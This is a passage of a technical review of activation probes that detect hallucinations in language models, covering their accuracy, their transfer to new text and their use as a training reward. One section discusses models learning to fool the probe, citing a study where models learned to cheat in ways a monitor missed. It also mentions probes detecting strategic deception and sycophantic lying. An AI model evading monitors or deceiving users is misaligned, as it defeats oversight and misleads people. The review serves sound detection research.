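where r is the recall and f the false positive rate. With the same probe, precision would be 76% if 30% of entities were false, and 13% if 2% were. A more reliable language model therefore makes the same probe's alarms less trustworthy.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.905 implies a recall of 72% at a 10% false positive rate, which matches the measured figure. The same assumption gives rough estimates for stricter thresholds:

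| False positive rate | False entities flagged, of 100 | Correct entities flagged, of 900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (measured) | 72 | 90 | 44% |
| 5% (estimated) | 58 | 45 | 56% |
| 1% (estimated) | 32 | 9 | 78% |

False alarms also accumulate over a long answer. If an answer contains 13 correct entities and each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9^13, or about 75%. False alarms probably cluster in certain answers, which would lower this figure. Even so, a system that discarded every answer with an alarm would discard many that contain no errors.

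The same probe is much more useful for deciding what to check. In the example, searching the web for the 162 flagged entities would cover 72 of the 100 errors, while searching for 162 entities chosen at random would cover about 16. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary search instead of the loss of a correct answer.

### Stopping when the score is high

Obeso and colleagues tested a more drastic response, which was to stop an answer if any token's score passed a threshold and replace it with a refusal such as "I don't know". They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that were very difficult for their models. They used LoRA probes trained with the strong KL penalty, which preserves the quality of the model's replies.

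Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76% of the questions and got 28% of those right. With a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19% and got 50% right. Multiplying the two percentages gives the number of right and wrong answers per 100 questions:

| Model | Right, without probe | Right, with probe | Wrong, without probe | Wrong, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2 | 9.6 | 54.9 | 9.5 |
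| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5 | 2.9 | 24.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 | 2.1 | 54.4 | 7.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.4 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 9.9 |

The probe removed 80% to 87% of the wrong answers. Obeso and colleagues estimate that it also removed about half of the correct answers, and they call the approach impractical for that reason. The loss of correct answers was 46% to 55% for three of the models, but about 61% for Gemma-2-9B and 71% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

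Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses c points. For Llama-3.3-70B, using the probe loses 11.6 correct answers and avoids 45.4 wrong ones, so it raises the total score if c is above 0.26, which is a small penalty.

The models in the SimpleQA test were wrong on most of the questions they attempted. Suppose instead that a model answered every question and was right 90% of the time. If the probe blocked the same shares of right and wrong answers as it did in the test, it would block 49 correct answers per 100 questions to avoid 8 wrong ones. That would help only if the penalty for a wrong answer were at least about six times the credit for a right one. The probe might block fewer correct answers on easier questions, but the SimpleQA test doesn't show whether it would.

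### Using probe scores as a training reward

A developer could use a probe to train the model to make fewer errors, instead of using it to block them. *Features as Rewards*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces different outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Checking every output by web search would be expensive, so a probe supplies the reward.

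The researchers trained four probes for Gemma-3-12B, using labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Unlike the linear probes described above, these can combine activations from several tokens. The first probe finds entities in the model's answer, and the second estimates whether each is a hallucination. When the second probe flags an entity, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a suitable remark. The third probe scores retractions, and the fourth scores corrections.

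The reward is that score multiplied by the original model's ratings for legibility and for staying on topic. A constraint also steers the model towards a 60:40 ratio of corrections to retractions, because retracting is easier to learn and the model could otherwise end up mostly retracting. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

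The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, mostly by correcting answers as the model wrote them. The trained model alone hallucinated 10% less than the original. Placing corrections in the text made the model's later claims more accurate, which accounted for another 35 percentage points. The remaining 13 points were the net effect of the corrections and retractions themselves. The full reduction also required generating 32 candidate remarks for each alarm and using the probes to choose one.

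Much of the benefit did not require reinforcement learning. The original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% when it had the same detection probes and could correct itself mid-answer. Training and choosing among 32 candidates therefore account for a little under half of the total reduction.

The hallucination probe had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation, where Gemini had already marked the entities. In use, another probe had to find the entities, and the hallucination probe caught 56% of the hallucinations. 85% of its alarms were correct, though that share would fall if hallucinations were rarer. The model then corrected 22% of the hallucinations it was alerted to and properly retracted another 36%, which together make up about 32% of all hallucinations.

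The trained model's answers had fewer errors but contained about as many checkable entities, averaging 63.4 compared with 63.6 for the original model's. Gemini rated the trained model's answers better in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. Most benchmark scores changed little, though MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

### Could the model learn to fool the probe?

Training rewards a high probe score, whether or not the facts are right. It could therefore change the model's activations so that the probe misclassifies them, or teach the model to write false text that the probe scores highly.

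Goodfire's design addresses the first risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the text written by the model in training, so changes to that model's activations can't affect the reward. The researchers also didn't reward the model for avoiding alarms from the two detection probes. The reward probes chose corrections equally well using the trained model's activations or the original's, which is evidence that training had not changed the model's internal representations much.

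A frozen copy can't prevent the second problem, because the model still controls the text. The main evidence that this problem didn't occur is that Gemini judged more of the corrections and retractions to be successful as training progressed. But Gemini also labelled the probes' training data, using much the same prompts and tools. If the model learned to write text that misleads Gemini, both the reward and the final evaluation could improve without the text becoming more accurate. The researchers tried to rule this out by checking labels by hand.

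*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports an experiment that penalised models during training whenever a probe detected cheating on a task. The models consistently learned to cheat in ways the probe missed. Goodfire rewarded good corrections instead of penalising detections, which may be safer, but its training lasted only 360 steps. Its researchers acknowledge that with more training, evading the probe might become easier than learning the intended behaviour.

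## Do probes trained on written falsehoods catch a model's own errors?

Probes trained on written or edited falsehoods catch some of a model's own errors. On text that a model wrote itself, their AUROCs have ranged from chance to nearly 0.8, usually well below their scores on text like their training data. Probes trained on a model's own errors sometimes do just as badly, so the written training data doesn't always explain the low scores.

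### Sentences from OPT-6.7b

Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7b a true statement from outside the True-False dataset and let it write the next sentence, always choosing the most probable token. They removed sentences that stated no fact, which left 245. Three people checked each one by web search, agreed 98% of the time, and judged 48.6% true. The researchers then trained their classifier on the whole True-False dataset, 14 times for each layer, and averaged the results.

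| Layer | Accuracy on unseen written topics | Accuracy on generated sentences | Same, with a reset threshold | AUROC on generated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65% | 56% | 65% | 0.66 |
| 20 | 71% | 60% | 66% | 0.72 |
| 24 | 69% | 61% | 70% | 0.74 |
| 28 | 65% | 64% | 71% | 0.76 |
| 32 (last) | 64% | 62% | 71% | 0.76 |

Layer 20, the best layer for written statements, lost 11 points on the generated sentences, while layer 28 lost about one. After the researchers reset the threshold using some of the generated sentences, every layer except layer 20 did about as well as on written topics, or better. This comparison slightly favours the generated sentences, because the researchers did not reset the threshold for the written topics. Much of the signal still carried over, but a researcher with only written statements would have picked the wrong layer and the wrong threshold.

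Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the classifier classified too many of the generated sentences as true because it does so with anything plausible. These sentences were also vaguer than those made from templates. All three checkers marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, though Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter.

With only 245 sentences, each accuracy has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Servedio and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same sentences and got very similar results, which confirms the calculations but doesn't make the sample larger.

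### Edited and sampled responses on three tasks

CH-Wang and colleagues tested transfer in both directions between "organic" responses, sampled from Llama-2-13B, and "synthetic" ones, in which people or programs had created a mismatch with the source. The scores below are F1 for deciding whether a response contains any hallucination.

| Training data → test data | News summaries | Conversation | Restaurant descriptions |
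|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled → sampled | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Edited → sampled | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Random flagging, on sampled | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Edited → edited | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Sampled → edited | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

F1 scores should be compared with a baseline because F1 rises with the share of hallucinated items. A detector that flags every response has perfect recall, and its precision equals the hallucinated share q, so its F1 is 2q/(1 + q). For the edited sets, q is 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. For the sampled responses, CH-Wang and colleagues tuned the rate of random flagging to maximize F1.

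Against that baseline, the probes trained on edited data look much weaker. They clearly beat random flagging on news summaries, barely beat it on conversation and matched it on restaurant descriptions. A score based on the average log probability of the response's tokens did about as well, at 0.64, 0.81 and 0.72.

In the other direction, probes trained on sampled text scored nearly as high on edited data as probes trained on edited data in two tasks, conversation and restaurant description. This suggests that the probes trained on sampled text learned a signal common to both kinds of error, while those trained on edited data relied partly on traces of the editing.

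News summaries are the exception, with an F1 of 0.17. At that score, the probe found only about a tenth of the hallucinated summaries, unless most of its alarms were false. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that differences in annotation instructions may be the cause, since the edited summaries came from another team's dataset. A badly placed threshold could produce the same F1, so the score doesn't show which explanation is right. The edited training set for news was also smaller than the sampled one.

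### From plausible falsehoods to a model's own answers

If a probe succeeds on written statements only because random swaps produce absurd falsehoods, it should fail when the false statements are plausible. Servedio and colleagues tested this with their low-perplexity falsehoods. On the five table-based topics, probes trained on the original True-False dataset averaged 83% accuracy on the original statements and 74% on the plausible ones for Llama 2-7b, using the best layer. For OPT-6.7b, the figures were 72% and 65%. Some of the original accuracy therefore came from easy falsehoods, but the probes still worked fairly well without them.

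Training on plausible falsehoods made little difference. Accuracy on the plausible test statements was 77% for Llama 2-7b and 64% for OPT-6.7b, although the new training sets were less than a third the size of the original.

Servedio and colleagues then built a dataset from the models' own answers. Each model answered TriviaQA questions ten times in full sentences, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. The researchers kept only questions that the model got right about half the time, reasoning that it must have some knowledge of these facts. This left about 5,000 sentences per model, answering questions from 14 quiz websites.

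Probes trained on the True-False dataset averaged between 54% and 58% on OPT-6.7b's answers, depending on the layer. Probes trained on the model's own answers from the other 13 websites averaged between 56% and 58%. For Llama 2-7b, training on its own answers gave 59% at best. Resetting the threshold didn't improve the results for either model.

Servedio and colleagues conclude that the probes don't generalise well to generated text. But probes trained on generated text did no better, so the mismatch between training and test data can't be the main reason for the low scores. The choice of questions probably matters more. Each question comes with about as many right answers as wrong ones, so recognising which questions are hard for the model doesn't improve a probe's score.

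### A better result with a newer model

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on short factual statements, drawn largely from the same datasets, and tested them on Llama-3.1-8B's own trivia answers. The model answered each question 20 times, after a prompt containing 20 worked examples. Overall, 55.3% of its answers were correct. The best probe, a linear one, accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. Per 1,000 answers, that works out as follows:

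| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 553 correct answers | 514 | 39 |
| 447 wrong answers | 288 | 159 |

The probe caught just over a third of the wrong answers at a false positive rate of 7%. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves with the same spread, its AUROC is about 0.78. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* reports a similar AUROC, 0.76 to 0.77, for linear probes trained on trivia answers with Qwen3 models. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ, but it gives no sign that training on written statements made the probe much worse.

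Bao and colleagues kept every question, including those Llama-3.1-8B could not answer, so their probe could benefit from detecting unfamiliar subjects. Llama-3.1-8B may also represent truth more consistently than Llama-2-7B. When they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, the probes beat chance on four of six topics for Llama-3.1-8B and on none for Llama-2-7B. Running both models on the same questions would show whether the choice of questions or the model matters more.

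### Two apparent collapses

The most discouraging result comes from a small pilot by Lee and colleagues. On written TruthfulQA answers, their best probe for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.943. They then used the difference-of-means direction from the written answers to score 817 answers the model had generated, 370 of them hallucinated. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. The cosine between that direction and the one computed from the generated answers was −0.095, so the two were almost at right angles. Lee and colleagues conclude that the geometry they measured doesn't carry over directly to free generation.

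The drop is smaller than it looks, because the two scores come from different kinds of probe. On written TruthfulQA answers, the plain difference of means reached only 0.815 for the base version of the same model. A fairer comparison is therefore 0.82 with 0.48, which is still a complete loss of signal. The small cosine is less informative, because Lee and colleagues found an average cosine of only about 0.12 between the directions for different written datasets. Changing the dataset can therefore rotate the direction almost as far as switching to generated answers.

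Hussain and Kantarcioglu report a similar drop for DRIFT, a linear probe on the differences between activations at four layers of Llama-3.3-70B. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 on HaluEval's written answers to 0.62 on generated answers. The length gap in HaluEval probably inflated the first score. The second score may also be low because errors in generated answers are harder to detect, whatever the training data.

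Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained a probe without human labels by corrupting answers automatically, for example by swapping a name, changing a number or adding a negation. It scored 0.57 on RAGTruth, and DRIFT, which was trained on RAGTruth itself, scored only 0.47. Probes in *Grounding Probes* reached 0.88 to 0.89 on that dataset. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 RAGTruth responses, a fifth of them for testing. With so little data, and with DRIFT also scoring low, the 0.57 is weak evidence that probes learn little about real errors from edited ones.

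### Are written falsehoods too implausible?

A probe trained on random swaps may learn to detect surprise, which helps little with a model's own errors because these are usually likely continuations. To illustrate the possible harm, suppose a probe uses two independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The first is a weak signal of falsity and averages 1 point higher for false statements than for true ones. The second measures surprise and averages 3 points higher for written falsehoods than for true statements, but is no higher for the model's own errors.

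Linear discriminant analysis then gives these results:

| Training data | Weights (falsity, surprise) | AUROC on written statements | AUROC on the model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 1, 3 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Half written, half own | 1, 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Own | 1, 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The probe trained on written statements picks up the information needed to detect the model's own errors, but a feature that no longer helps outweighs it. With its original threshold, the probe would also classify about 90% of these errors as true. A new threshold would correct that bias but would not improve the AUROC.

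The example resembles what Azaria and Mitchell saw when their classifier called too many generated sentences true. Servedio and colleagues' results give more direct support, since accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points when the falsehoods became plausible. But implausibility can't explain why probes trained on the models' own trivia answers also did badly.

### Is reading a sentence different from producing it?

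A model's activations are almost the same whether it generates a text or reads it after the same prompt, because later tokens can't affect earlier vectors. A researcher can therefore recover the activations from generation by feeding the finished text back in, as CH-Wang and colleagues did. The numerical precision must match, however. *Grounding Probes* found that AUROC dropped when the precision differed between fitting the probe and using it.

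CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B as those models read responses written by Llama-2-13B, and found no significant difference in accuracy. This is good evidence that a probe can detect an error from the activations of a model that only read it, at least when the source text is in the prompt.

The surrounding text could still matter, because a written statement usually stands alone while an answer follows a question. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained probes on plain statements and tested them on similar statements in a chat format. AUROC was 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B, compared with about 0.98 for probes trained and tested in the same format. The change in format may therefore explain a small loss in some models, but not a drop to chance.

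### Does a model commit itself too early?

Azaria and Mitchell also give the example "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of Niger". Many African countries have names that begin with "the republic of", but Tiztoutine is in Morocco, a kingdom, so no country name could correctly follow those words.

These errors should be among the easiest for a probe trained on written statements to catch. If the model has learned that the town is in Morocco, its activations after "Niger" may reflect the conflict, just as they would for a sentence a researcher wrote. Early commitment therefore helps to explain how a model can write something that a probe then classifies as false. It explains failed transfer poorly, and the evidence for it is a few examples rather than a count of how often it happens.

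It could matter, though, for probes that score each token during generation. At "the republic of", the sentence does not yet contain a false claim, so a probe trained on completed statements may give no warning until the model has written "Niger".

### Do written sets test facts the model already knows?

Researchers often train probes on written statements about well-known facts, but many hallucinations concern facts the model never learned. In those cases, a probe can at best detect that the subject is unfamiliar to the model.

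Research on deception offers indirect support. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* trained probes on simple data, such as responses to instructions to be honest or deceptive. The probes detected more realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, including concealed insider trading, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. The model has the truth available in such cases, and probes trained on artificial data transfer very well to them. But deception may also leave traces that honest mistakes lack, such as signs of an intention to mislead.

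Servedio and colleagues' probes did badly on trivia questions that the models could sometimes answer, which seems to contradict this, but a model can be right half the time without knowing the answer. Llama 2-7b named both Arthur and Lancelot as Guinevere's husband, and it may have assigned the two names about equal probability. A better test would take a probe trained on written statements and compare its recall on two groups of errors, those on questions the model nearly always answers correctly and those on questions it never answers correctly.

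### The case for mixing both kinds of data

Written statements are easy to produce and mostly well labelled, and they can be enough to train a useful detector. Bao and colleagues' probe, trained without any labelled answers from the model, removed a third of the wrong trivia answers. On MMLU exam questions, where the test answers came from the exam rather than the model, their statement-trained probes generally outperformed probes trained on MMLU.

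Detectors that read only the text give some further support. *HalluPeer* (2026) fine-tuned language models on peer reviews with artificially inserted errors, then tested them on 1,161 real reviews containing 20 genuine errors. The best detector it reported, based on Qwen3-32B, found all 20. Its false positive rate was 22.1%, or roughly 250 false alarms, so about 7% of its warnings were correct. Xie and colleagues also found that detectors trained on synthetic errors could detect errors from other generators and tasks. Neither result shows that a probe on activations would transfer as well.

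Evidence for mixing training data is encouraging but indirect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes for Llama-3.3-70B trained only on written statements failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the datasets together, including the sycophantic lies, scored highly on every one. A single linear probe can therefore cover written statements and several kinds of dishonesty if it is trained on examples of each, but these experiments did not test errors that a model makes out of ignorance.

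*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tested a related tool, a language model trained to interpret another model's activations. Part of its training is predicting nearby text from those activations. Using reasoning written by the model being interpreted, instead of web text, for that part raised the tool's score, adjusted for guessing, from 0.244 to 0.274. The gain was modest, and the tool learns to do much more than detect errors.

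In the invented example above, the half-and-half mixture recovers most of the accuracy lost by training on written statements alone, but training on the model's own text still does best. Mixing would therefore make most sense when researchers have too few of the model's labelled errors to fit a good probe. Researchers have yet to test this by training probes on the same few hundred labelled answers from the model, with and without thousands of written statements, and comparing them on new answers from that model.

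Until someone runs that experiment, the best-supported use of a small set of labelled answers from the model is to set the threshold for a probe whose weights were fitted on written statements, as Azaria and Mitchell tried. These answers could also guide the choice of layer, if the researcher keeps others aside for the final test.

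## Does a probe carry over to new subjects, tasks and wording?

Probes usually keep most of their accuracy when only the subject of the text changes, but they often lose it when the task changes, for example from answering questions to summarising, or when statements take more steps to check. Even the word "not" can make a probe fail, although training on more varied statements largely solves this problem.

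### Adding the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested the classifier on negated statements, and it failed. They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in its training data but not in general.

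Marks and Tegmark dealt with this by training on statements together with their negations. Probes trained this way on one topic also worked on other topics and on unfamiliar sentence structures. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain both the failure and the remedy with a simple approximation of an activation vector:

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The second vector, t_P, reverses its meaning when a statement is negated: it is added to the activations of true affirmative statements and false negated ones, and subtracted from the rest.

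A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements has weights of 2(t_G + t_P). For negated statements, the mean activation of the true ones minus that of the false ones is 2(t_G − t_P). The gap between the probe's average scores for true and false negated statements is therefore

2(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_P is longer than t_G, the gap is negative and the probe tends to rank false negated statements above true ones. If the two are equally long, the probe does no better than guessing, and if t_G is longer, the probe transfers to negated statements. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves weights of 2t_G.

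The relative strength of t_G and t_P depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on affirmative city statements and tested them on negated ones. At layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on the affirmative statements, but on the negated ones they almost always scored false statements above true ones (AUROC near 0). At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, t_G was dominant and the probes transferred well.

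Bürger and colleagues had studied only layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a closely related model. Poulis and colleagues therefore argue that the two directions capture a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth. High accuracy on affirmative statements is thus a poor guide to choosing a layer for a detector, because a probe at layer 5 would classify those statements accurately but get nearly every negated statement wrong.

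The two directions still make a useful detector at layer 12. Bürger and colleagues learned them from five topics, and t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements on the sixth with high accuracy. It also separated true from false comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", while t_P did not. Their complete classifier distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. Ordinary logistic regression did about as well on new topics but much worse on new types of statement.

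Probes seem to transfer between wordings more easily in larger models. Marks and Tegmark compared three LLaMA-2 models on statements containing "larger than" or "smaller than". In the 7B model, the statements mostly cluster by surface features, such as whether they contain the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false "larger than" statements separate in the opposite direction from "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, both kinds separate along a common direction. The comparison covers only one model family, but the change with size resembles the one Poulis and colleagues found from early to later layers within a single model.

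Rewording and typing errors can also cause problems for probes. Haller and colleagues (2025) made such changes to statements in *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle*, and Poulis and colleagues cite the results as evidence that truth probes are more fragile than researchers had assumed. Training on negations wouldn't necessarily help, because a misspelt statement has the same truth value as the original.

### Harder statements

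A new statement can be harder to check than the training statements even if it concerns the same facts. Poulis and colleagues tested this with claims about cities and countries. One set of statements lists two cities, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". Another lists five cities and makes the same kind of claim about how many are in a country.

A probe trained on the two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city lists, while one trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82. The signal is weaker for long lists, since 0.82 is well below the near-perfect scores possible on short ones. The probe trained on short lists also fails to detect most of the signal that remains.

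The two-city statements probably don't require counting. A model can check whether both cities are in France, just as it would for two claims joined by "and". This shortcut no longer works with three or more cities, and Poulis and colleagues found that probes began to do worse at that point, even on data like their training set. A likely reason is that the model hasn't finished counting when it reaches the full stop, so its activations there contain little for any probe to detect.

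Similarly, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic carried over better to geography than to arithmetic with more steps. At layer 25, a probe trained on single operations, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities. Its scores were lower on sums with two operations and lower still on sums with three. A probe trained on two operations stayed below an AUROC of 0.65 on three.

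The harder statements in these tests are also longer, so the tests vary length as well as difficulty. The four models that Poulis and colleagues studied have at most 9 billion parameters, and a more capable model might be able to count five cities before the end of the sentence. Their results also concern a single forward pass. If a model writes out its reasoning first, a probe on the final answer might have more information to use.

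### Asking the model to check the statement

Poulis and colleagues also placed the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and the word "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the new probe directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. Probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy at some layers when the researchers added the question. Results were similar when they replaced the final colon with a full stop, so the change in the last token was not the cause.

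Instructions can also improve transfer when both the training and test data include them. A probe trained on sums with two operations did poorly on simple statements about cities when neither set had instructions. With instructions in both, its average AUROC was 0.96. The instructions may prompt the model to judge correctness more uniformly across subjects. Researchers who train a probe on bare statements and then use it in a chat system lose this benefit and also change the format between training and use.

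### Other kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested whether probes for Llama-3.3-70B transfer between five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. The probes transferred very well. For example, one trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

These tests change the kind of truth but little else. For four of the five kinds, Gemini 3 Pro wrote both the true statements and their false versions, and the model under study received each statement as the reply to "Please tell me a fact". Any trace Gemini left when turning a true statement into a false one could help a probe on all four sets. The ethical statements came from another dataset and used a different format, so transfer to and from them is better evidence of a shared signal.

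Probes trained on these five kinds failed on sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The researchers first recorded the model's answers to science and maths questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Each lie has an honest counterpart with the same question and biography, but with a user who prefers the model's original answer. The results were much the same when the researchers kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly.

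Training to follow instructions and chat may contribute to this failure. Probes for ordinary truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model, before such training, and 0.62 in the chat version. However, 0.74 is still too low for reliable detection, so this training explains only part of the problem.

The lowest AUROC in the paper, about 0.28, came from a probe trained on one unusual dataset and tested on the five ordinary kinds of truth. The prompt in that dataset tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects falsehoods and a true statement counts as the lie. Reversing the probe's output would raise its score to 0.72, so it had learned something related to literal truth, but had also learned from these labels to treat true statements as lies. The 0.55 on sycophantic lying is close to the 0.5 expected by chance and indicates almost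 no usable signal, even in reverse.

When a probe was trained on all the datasets together, the best single direction classified between 85% and 100% of the examples in each dataset correctly. This doesn't show that the probe would work on a new kind of truth or lying, because the training data included every kind in the test.

To see why a narrow probe misses the shared direction, the researchers removed the directions that worked across many datasets and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were still accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the others. A dataset therefore contains both general and dataset-specific clues to whether a statement is true, and ordinary training does not favour the general ones.

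### Can the angle between two probes predict transfer?

Researchers often compare probes by the cosine of the angle between their weights. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* adjusts this measure for how much the activations vary in each direction:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

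Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have weights of (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is −24/26, or −0.92, so they look nearly opposite. Their adjusted cosine is (100 − 25)/(100 + 25) = 0.6. The probes' scores mostly agree because both probes give the same weight to the first coordinate, which varies much more than the second.

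Across pairs of datasets, the adjusted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is not very surprising, because a probe trained on the test domain almost reproduces the labels there, so another probe that gives similar scores must also be accurate. The adjusted cosine also can't predict transfer to a domain without labels, because it requires a probe trained on that domain. It is mainly useful for showing that ordinary cosines can mislead, since two probes can be almost at right angles, like those of Poulis and colleagues with and without instructions, and still give similar scores.

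### New subjects and answer lengths

Long answers provide some of the best evidence for transfer. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on long factual answers and trivia, then tested them on HealthBench, a set of medical prompts they had kept out of training. The linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.87 on both HealthBench and LongFact. The one for Llama-3.1-8B had 0.86 on HealthBench and 0.85 on LongFact.

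The uncertainty measures did worse on the medical prompts than on LongFact. For the 70B model, semantic entropy fell from 0.71 to 0.60, and perplexity fell from 0.71 to 0.64. The probe was more accurate and more stable than these measures, although one might expect them to work better on a new subject because they need no labelled data.

The change of subject was modest, though, because the training prompts already included some biological topics. Like the training data, the medical answers were long and scored by individual entity. The test therefore supports using a broadly trained probe on a new specialist subject, but it gives less evidence about whether the probe carries over to a new format.

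Probes carry over better from long answers to short trivia answers than the other way round. Linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B trained only on long answers scored less than 0.05 below trivia-trained probes when tested on trivia. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 below those trained on long answers when tested on long answers. Adding more trivia examples improved the trivia-trained probes but didn't close the gap.

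A long answer contains many short claims, so a probe trained on long text has probably learned something about short answers too. Training on trivia answers doesn't teach a probe to find an error among correct statements. The labels may also contribute to the gap between the two kinds of probe, because only probes trained on long answers could learn the quirks of the web-search labels used in testing.

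### New tasks

Obeso and colleagues also tested their probes on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The training data contained no mathematics tasks, yet the linear probes had AUROCs of 0.86 for the 70B model and 0.85 for the 8B model. This suggests that the probes detect something broader than invented names and dates. For the 8B model, however, semantic entropy did just as well without any labelled data.

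The probe may have done well on this test partly because of solution length. A mathematical solution has no entities to score, so Obeso and colleagues gave each solution the highest score of any of its tokens. A longer solution has more tokens and so more chances of a high score. If harder problems lead to both longer solutions and more mistakes, the probe could rank solutions partly by length. Comparing the probe with a ranking by length alone would show how much of the 0.86 length explains.

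*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* reports much worse results for tasks based on a source text. A linear probe for Llama-2-7B had an AUROC of 0.80 when its training and test data mixed all three RAGTruth tasks. The same kind of probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.51 on SQuAD, where the model answers questions about short Wikipedia passages. A probe trained on SQuAD scored 0.69 on SQuAD but only 0.45 to 0.54 on RAGTruth.

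Much of the 0.80 probably came from the confounder described earlier, the high share of hallucinations in RAGTruth's business descriptions. The prompts for these descriptions contain structured data in a distinctive format, and the researchers found that a probe could identify them perfectly. When they trained and tested probes within a single task, where this clue doesn't help, AUROC was only 0.64 to 0.69. SQuAD has no business descriptions, so a probe that relied on recognising them couldn't use that clue there.

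Probes also transferred poorly between the three RAGTruth tasks, scoring 0.45 to 0.56. But that comparison used one layer for every task, and the probes scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even on their own tasks, so their scores had little room to fall. The probes in *Grounding Probes* did much better on RAGTruth, so testing transfer with better probes might have been fairer.

The way the researchers calculated AUROC may also make the probes look worse. Most of the linear probe's AUROCs for Llama-2-7B match its average recall over the two classes, as they would if AUROC were calculated from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. If the researchers calculated it that way, a badly placed threshold would lower the AUROC even when the probe ranks the statements well. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the corrected probe's AUROC stayed at 0.99 after a shift in the data, but calculating it from yes-or-no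 predictions would give about 0.69. A new threshold might therefore fix some of the near-chance results.

This objection doesn't apply to *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, which also found weak transfer. Using Gemma 3 12B, it trained on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions) and tested on the third.

| Dataset kept out of training | Linear probe | With trained prompt vectors |
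|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Medical exams | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| School mathematics | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The extra vectors clearly improved scores on familiar data but helped noticeably only on trivia. The three datasets differ greatly. A trivia answer is a few words, a mathematics answer is a worked solution ending in a number, and an exam answer is a choice from a list. A probe trained on only two of them has little chance to learn which clues all three share.

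### Training on many datasets

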